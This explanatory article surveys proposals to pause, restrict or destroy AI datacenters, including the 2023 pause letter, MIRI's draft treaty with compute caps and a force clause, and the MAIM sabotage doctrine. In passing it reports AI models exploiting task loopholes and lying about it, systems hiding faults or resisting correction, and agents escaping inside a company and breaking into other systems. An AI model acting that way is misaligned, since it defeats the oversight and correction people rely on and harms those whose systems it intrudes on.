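# Calls to shut down or destroy AI datacenters, and how they relate to AI safety research

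## What AI datacenters are and what kinds of shutdown are proposed

AI datacenters are buildings, or campuses of buildings, full of computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI will cause human extinction have asked governments to shut them down, and a few have argued that states should be ready to destroy a datacenter that defies an international ban. Residents and lawmakers who want fewer datacenters often have other reasons, such as electricity bills or air pollution. Researchers in mainstream AI safety try to reduce the dangers of AI while companies continue to build it.

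### Chips, training and inference

The most important part of an AI datacenter is the AI chip, a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and analysts compare facilities by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common GPU, that would match their output. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so operators mount them close together in racks. One standard rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 GPUs. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, such a rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary datacenter. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators cool the chips with liquid.

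Companies use these machines both to train models and to run them. In training, software processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model predicts well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question in ChatGPT, is called inference. Engineers measure the computation for both in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts a recent training run for frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a single chatbot reply at roughly 10¹⁴. On those figures, one training run takes as much arithmetic as a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users.

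That is why developers need thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 GPUs, each achieving about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one GPU more than 10,000 years, and all 25,000 about five months of uninterrupted work. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. A year later, Epoch AI still listed that run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest publicly known.

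In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown about 3.5 times a year. Costs rise more slowly because chips provide more compute per dollar each year. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models as on final training runs. A rule that covered only large final runs would therefore leave much AI research unaffected.

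### Why frontier AI sits in few places

Epoch AI estimates that one large American campus will cost about $32 billion in construction and computing equipment. Very few companies can pay for several at once. Epoch AI found that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that all of these firms except Oracle together expected to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level.

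Electricity supply also limits where AI datacenters can be built. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that, as of November 2026, the computers in the largest AI datacenter could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. American AI datacenters together may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the power the United States generates and 2.5% of China's, but would be a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. A smaller country can therefore host one or two giant sites but would struggle to host a whole industry of them.

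### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI much better than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science, strategy, persuasion and designing further AI. People who fear it point out that humans control their surroundings mostly by thinking better than everything else in them, and have never managed something that plans better than they do. Training a model also takes so much more computing power than using it that the chips that trained it over months can then run a very large number of copies. This adds to the worry, because the first superintelligence would probably arrive as many copies working at high speed.

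Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers don't write a modern model's behaviour directly. They train the model by rewarding good results, and it can earn the reward in ways they did not intend, much as a pupil can pass an exam by learning how the examiner marks. Developers who notice such a fault in today's systems can usually retrain the model. Those who want a halt argue that this will no longer work once a system is clever enough to hide the fault or resist correction, so alignment would have to work the first time.

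People who expect superintelligence soon and expect alignment to fail have a reason to focus on datacenters. Ideas and code are easy to copy, but chips that draw a gigawatt of power form a large installation in a known jurisdiction, and they argue that nobody can train or run a dangerous model without it. People who expect safety research to keep pace will mostly see the medical advances and income that a shutdown would sacrifice, and will want the datacenters left on.

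### Five proposals under one name

Press coverage often merges at least five different proposals, and they disagree even about whether a single existing machine should stop.

| Proposal | Who acts | Against what | On what authority | What happens to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by developers | AI companies | New training runs above a set size | Their own agreement, with a government order as the fallback | They stay on, and finished models keep running |
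| Datacenter moratorium | Local, regional or national lawmakers | New buildings and extensions | Ordinary law | They stay on |
| Treaty halt | Governments, jointly | Work towards more capable AI, wherever it happens | An international treaty, with force as the last resort | Inspectors monitor them or owners switch them off; states destroy them only if another state defies the ban |
| Sabotage between rivals | One state acting alone | A rival's bid for AI dominance | The state's own claim to be defending itself | The rival loses its machines; the saboteur may keep its own |
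| Unlawful destruction | Individuals or small groups | Whatever they choose to attack | None | The attackers try to wreck them |

A pause by developers would hold back a company's next big training run but let it keep building datacenters and installing chips. A moratorium on new datacenters would do nearly the opposite, since the company could still train the most powerful model in history in an existing building. A moratorium would also take effect slowly. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a ban that spared projects already under way would let capacity grow for roughly that long. Many supporters would not mind, because their aim was never to stop AI. Some have local grievances, such as the one Ostrovsky describes in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in neighbourhoods after xAI installed gas turbines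 to power a datacenter.

A treaty halt would cover both chips and training in every country it could reach, with no fixed end date. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI also campaign against more capable AI, not just against buildings. A halt has to deal with the chips that already exist, because a government that hid a large stock of them could continue training in secret. This is why monitoring is stressed and why the question of force arises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted in a 2023 TIME essay that states might have to bomb a datacenter that broke the ban. Under that scheme, datacenters would be destroyed only for defying the ban, and those whose owners let inspectors in would be left alone.

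Sabotage between rival states does not require a shared rule. A government may threaten to cripple a competitor's AI project to keep it from getting decisively ahead, as in the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), while training frontier models of its own. The threat succeeds if nobody ever carries it out. Supporters of a treaty want all sides to stop, whereas this kind of deterrence could leave every side still building AI under the threat of sabotage.

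An individual who attacks a datacenter commits a crime and endangers the people who work there. No law or treaty authorizes the attack, and no court or parliament has weighed the reasons for it beforehand. The slogan "bomb the datacenters" could equally describe this crime, treaty enforcement or a strike by a rival, so readers can't tell which is meant unless someone specifies who would do the bombing.

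### The pause letter of March 2023

The developers' pause is the mildest of the five proposals and was the first to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for other measures, including new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research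 and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability".

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and by 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The early lists are not fully reliable because pranksters added people's names without their consent before the institute tightened its checks.

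The Future of Life Institute's open letter did not require anyone to switch off chips. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explains that products already on the market would stay in use, most AI research would continue, and the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested a limit on training compute, which it said most researchers regarded as a good proxy for a system's power. Institute staff believed that the companies would like to slow down but feared losing ground, and that a joint promise would relieve the pressure on each. They also pointed to the precedent of biologists in the 1970s, who halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, and then resumed work.

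The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". At best, the pause could have been a start, providing a little time and useful evidence that the leading companies were able to stop together.

No leading developer paused after the letter, and governments did not impose the moratorium that the signatories had proposed as a fallback. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru was among those who thought it focused on science-fiction dangers at the expense of harms already happening. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. By then, builders were working on a single American datacenter campus that Epoch AI expected to have more than 250 times the computing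 power of the machine that trained GPT-4.

Others objected that the letter was far too weak. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had signed it, but his colleague Yudkowsky refused, writing in TIME that six months was not enough for a problem that might take decades to solve.

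## A treaty that halts advanced AI and is enforced by states

MIRI, the Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, spent most of its first two decades on technical alignment research. According to Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it turned towards policy and public communication in mid-2023 because its staff feared companies would build very powerful AI before anyone had solved the safety problems. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a ban to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. Two months later, four of their colleagues published a draft international agreement that spells out what a ban would involve.

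### The reasons for a worldwide ban

The argument for the treaty has five premises. The first two are that superintelligence would probably be fatal and that alignment is not on track, so development has to stop. The third is that building superintelligence requires chips that inspectors can trace, so inspectors should control them. The fourth is that superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, so every country has to comply. The fifth is that some government may refuse, so the others must be ready to use force. A reader who accepts the danger can still doubt that the chips are traceable or that force would help.

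Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that present methods are likely to produce AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, because training sets the numbers inside a model and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. A superintelligence with such goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some large aim that gave no weight to human survival. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he and many other researchers regard everyone's death as the most likely result.

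The case for the draft agreement requires less confidence than that. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. They add that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This lower threshold makes the case easier to accept, but a 10% risk justifies a very burdensome ban only if the ban would remove much of the risk and no lighter measure would, which the argument's other premises have to show.

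Yudkowsky says alignment must succeed on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He noted that AI took more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and guessed that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it, though people disagree about how far such faults predict disaster. Some companies plan to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at it, and that any system good enough may already be dangerous.

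If the premise about chips holds, governments have something to control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Governments could monitor so few factories fairly easily, but finding the chips already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China despite American export controls. Even the lower figure is about four times the number of GPUs OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4.

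A ban in one country would achieve little if the danger crosses borders. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that if only Iceland allowed AI datacenters, companies could build a superintelligence there, and it would kill people in every other country too. He contrasts this with climate policy, where preventing a single coal plant makes the world slightly cooler. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because others would finish the work a little later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

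The case for the treaty also assumes that states must be prepared to use force, because inspectors can detect secret cheating but cannot stop a government that cheats openly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI's researchers think it would not survive a single superintelligence. Yudkowsky therefore argues that states should announce in advance how they would respond to anyone who defied a ban, so that nobody miscalculates and they never have to act. He is referring to force used by governments under known rules, and he rejects attacks by individuals.

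### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

In an essay published by TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said he might exempt AI trained only for biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the deal. Under his proposal, governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods improved.

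The essay became notorious for a sentence about countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found such a country building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

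Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note dated 31 March, Yudkowsky answered that he meant conventional weapons, that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance that threatened to strike a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

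Critics focused on the airstrike, but the demand to shut down every large GPU cluster would have affected far more machines, including all those in cooperating countries. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any part of the proposal. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create better options and that he expected everyone to die.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI later began its own draft after members of Congress and others asked what legislation would help, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November 2025 version has fifteen articles, each with notes on its purpose and precedents. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for negotiators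 to change, and call its numbers their best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the treaty as the sole initial members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, review training runs and update the limits. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips freely or run large numbers of them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

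The central rules limit the amount of computation in a training run.

| Size of the training run | What the draft would allow |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train, except under special exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
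| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Nobody may train, with the same possible exemptions |

These limits are very low. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the ceiling allows, and GPT-4 more than ten times as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had crossed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep offering those models, partly because many have been released for public download and nobody can recall them. But developers could not train similar models or improve the existing ones much.

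Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They set the limit below the amount used for the best models of the time to leave a margin for error, since nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They compare this limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of existing warships.

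A limit on training alone would lose its effect over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, so after two years 16 chips could do what had taken 144. The draft would therefore ban or supervise research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, new ways of making those chips, and training spread across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing research on banned topics.

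Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible here because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. These methods might reveal a large secret laboratory, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Policing research is probably the least secure part of the plan, because the chip rules lose their value if someone discovers how to build advanced AI without the chips.

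### Inspections and the end of the halt

Inspectors would have continuous access to every registered chip site. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and ask operators to repeat a calculation to prove that they had declared it accurately. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slowly connected chips can still run a model but cannot easily be used to train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

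A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad.

The draft's weak point is its rule for approving challenge inspections. Each one needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first means both the United States and China, so on a plain reading either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country verify compliance independently through its own intelligence agencies, and by giving both all the information that the technical body collects. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to rely on satellites, informants and the threat of leaving the agreement. This resembles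 how the two superpowers checked each other's missiles in the Cold War, but it is much weaker than an international inspectorate with the right to go anywhere.

The halt would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to carry the work forward. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting these conditions could take decades, and they leave the details open. Because major changes require the council's agreement, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place by refusing to end it.

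Any country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### What sixteen chips can do

The draft would allow people to keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A standard datacenter rack of 72 GPUs would be well over the limit.

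The limit makes sense only together with the limits on training. An H100 can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that the owner uses a less precise number format, which doubles the chip's top speed, and gets half of that speed in practice. Sixteen chips then take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Either way, someone with 16 chips could secretly do a small training run that should have been reported, but a forbidden one would take years.

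Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. The table uses the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and compares the results with how hard Scher and colleagues expect it to be to find a cluster of each size.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | High |
| 100 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months | Fairly high |
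| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably low |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Low |

A site with a hundred thousand chips draws as much power as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. A thousand chips could cross the ceiling in about a month, and the draft expresses uncertainty about how easily anyone could find them, so it relies heavily on sales records, informants and inspections on the ground. Article V gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but under the slower timetable in the appendix, they might not finish registering the smallest ones until the second year.

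According to MIRI, the danger of crossing the ceiling is that someone violating the treaty with better methods could get far more out of the same computation. Crossing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since dozens of companies' models did so before 2026 without causing any deaths.

### Why the draft leaves chips running

The 2025 draft is milder about existing hardware than the TIME essay, in which Yudkowsky called for every large GPU cluster to be shut down. Scher and colleagues would let owners of large datacenters keep their buildings and chips, under inspection, and run existing AI services on them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track every one, although the council might limit the number.

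Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. The best argument for this is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a country that broke the ban would need to build a superintelligence. If the chips and factories still exist, a government can expel the inspectors and start training immediately. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the ceiling on the first day and complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about five months. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding destroyed chips and factories might take a decade or more, which would give other governments years to notice and respond.

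They decided that this extra time did not clearly justify the losses. People would lose every benefit of existing AI, and governments would lose a reason to join, since membership gives a country the right to use AI chips. They also believe that inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so destroying the chips would add little. They admit that they may have struck the wrong balance. As further safeguards, they mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, and locks that would stop new chips from working without regular approval from several countries.

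Their choice depends on what existing models can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running those models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that better models would make the inspectors' job harder or even impossible. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Anthropic's model Mythos later proved able to hack at the level of a nation state, and that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems. A treaty signed now would leave much more capable models running than Scher and colleagues had in mind. Inspectors would have to watch what people and programs did with those models, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody was training a new one.

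### The article on force

Article XII, headed "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. A member state could act if it had "credible evidence" that any state or other actor was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to try, in breach of the rules. The target would not need to have joined the agreement. The member state could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware", among other actions.

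The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, name the activities and assets it is targeting, state what would make it stop, and stop when that happens. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders considerable discretion. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, but this promise does not bind a target outside the agreement.

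A definition in Article II of the draft makes the test for using force easier to meet than it first appears. Anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so a state would not have to prove what the people at the datacenter intended. Evidence of a large unauthorized training run would be enough, even if its purpose was commercial.

The article also places few checks on the strongest members. A state can act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If the council can reach a finding only by consensus, as its general rule suggests, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Smaller countries would have to trust both powers to follow the rules, since nobody could enforce the rules against either one.

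Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many agreements leave such threats unspoken. They made theirs explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. Abecassis, one of the four, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The draft's precedents for the use of force are the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air raids on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The draft also claims a right of self-defence under the UN Charter. It is hard to say whether that claim would hold, or whether such a strike could start a nuclear war.

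### Authoritarianism, delay and political will

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse powers to track researchers and supervise computing, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. A halt would give governments time to prevent this. They address this argument to people who think alignment might work, since nobody could become a dictator by using a superintelligence that no one controlled.

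Yudkowsky points out that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, yet governments slowed their spread for decades without one. He argues that a ban would add only one rule for almost everyone, against spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal datacenter. That is a fair description of a ban on superintelligence, but MIRI's draft goes further, with a limit that applies to equipment worth about $500,000 and research rules that would cover university lecturers and people who publish papers. The comparison with nuclear controls is still useful, because American law has restricted the publication of nuclear research since 1946 and the country has remained a democracy.

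Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waited for proof might wait too long. Once a model with such an ability exists, stopping further training is no longer enough, and inspectors also have to control how people use the model. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret datacenters. These points support registering chips early more than they support halting training at once, because a government could register the chips now and decide about a halt later.

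The most common objection is that no government would sign. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. The United States would give up its lead in AI, and both it and China would have to admit foreign inspectors to valuable and sometimes secret facilities. MIRI responds in its summary that political will is often missing until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it, so a draft should be ready when that happens. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain attacks and begin to count their own chips, then set up hotlines and tell each other about large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate limits on training while jointly testing ways to verify them, and turn the result into a binding agreement.

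Politicians have since moved some way in this direction. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that US lawmakers presented a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. That week, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build it. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but argued that the situation required practical solutions. A bill and some speeches are still far from an agreement under which Chinese officials would inspect American datacenters, but they make it harder to argue that no politician would consider the idea.

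### Four possible futures

Six months before the draft agreement, Barnett and Scher compared the halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They use "Off Switch" for the laws, institutions and technical tools with which governments could stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and "Halt" for the decision to use them. They hope that people who doubt the risk of extinction will support building the Off Switch anyway, because the same tools would help against terrorism and other threats.

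In the scenario Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to shut down every rival project. A Light-Touch world would resemble the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, rivals would slow each other down with threats, a situation that closely resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Barnett and Scher rated each scenario for four kinds of catastrophe. One is "lock-in," in which harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

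| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they favour the plan the two already preferred. The low rating for the risk of war under a Halt is the most questionable, since it seems to assume that nearly every country cooperates. The agreement that Scher and three colleagues drafted later in the year relies on a readiness to attack countries that do not cooperate. Barnett and Scher concede that a Halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to resume development. They call the other three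 scenarios reckless and dangerous.

Threat of Sabotage comes closest to a Halt in its effects, but each government would need to see what the others were building and be able to disrupt it before it gave them a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher suspect that maintaining this situation might take so much mutual monitoring that the result would look much like an Off Switch.

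## Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI projects

MIRI's draft agreement needs American and Chinese signatures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published eight months earlier, argued that the two countries could restrain each other without an agreement, because each would sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies.

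They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation where neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still have destroyed it in return. Besides deterrence, their strategy calls for governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and for the United States to stay competitive, so they are not asking anyone to stop building AI.

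### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about what they call a strategic monopoly. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even learn to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If its engineers lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene whether it expects the project to succeed or to fail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not help much. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

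The United States and China have been only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this gap, which seems too small to give either country a monopoly, could widen suddenly during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next AI systems. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the human pace.

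In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a monopoly would follow, because AI might keep improving gradually, spies might steal the leader's models, and governments could probably still protect enough of their nuclear weapons to retaliate. But Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals might attack because they believed an American monopoly was coming, even if one was technically impossible.

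### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, a worried state would begin with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on datacenters, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. It would escalate gradually and only as far as necessary, which would give the other government several chances to back down and let the attacker find out whether milder measures work.

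Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, that they expected this to become "the default regime". To make it less dangerous, they recommended that governments talk to each other about red lines, the activities that would provoke sabotage. They also recommended that companies build datacenters away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and that states accept inspections and other checks, so that nobody attacks a datacenter that only runs a consumer chatbot.

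Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Following this advice would leave some of each government's most valuable machines exposed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. But good security at an AI company keeps out terrorists as well as foreign governments, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI away from terrorists. Their proposal would therefore require a level of protection that stops terrorists but not foreign governments.

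### How MAIM differs from a treaty halt

Under MAIM, a company could do a training run hundreds of times larger than MIRI's draft would allow, sell the model to the public and start on the next one, as long as no rival government saw the work as a bid for dominance. MAIM is meant to preserve a balance of power, which a country that falls behind can restore by catching up.

So MAIM is less useful to people who think superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Two governments could watch each other closely, advance at the same pace and both build a system that neither knew how to control. Hendrycks and colleagues count loss of control among the reasons for sabotage, but a government will act on that danger only if it believes in it. Otherwise MAIM offers delay, which helps only if alignment researchers use the time well.

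Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They think that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that a government afraid of sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in. If they are right, MAIM could lead to something like MIRI's treaty, much as Barnett and Scher suspected their Threat of Sabotage scenario might.

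### Seven conditions for deterrence

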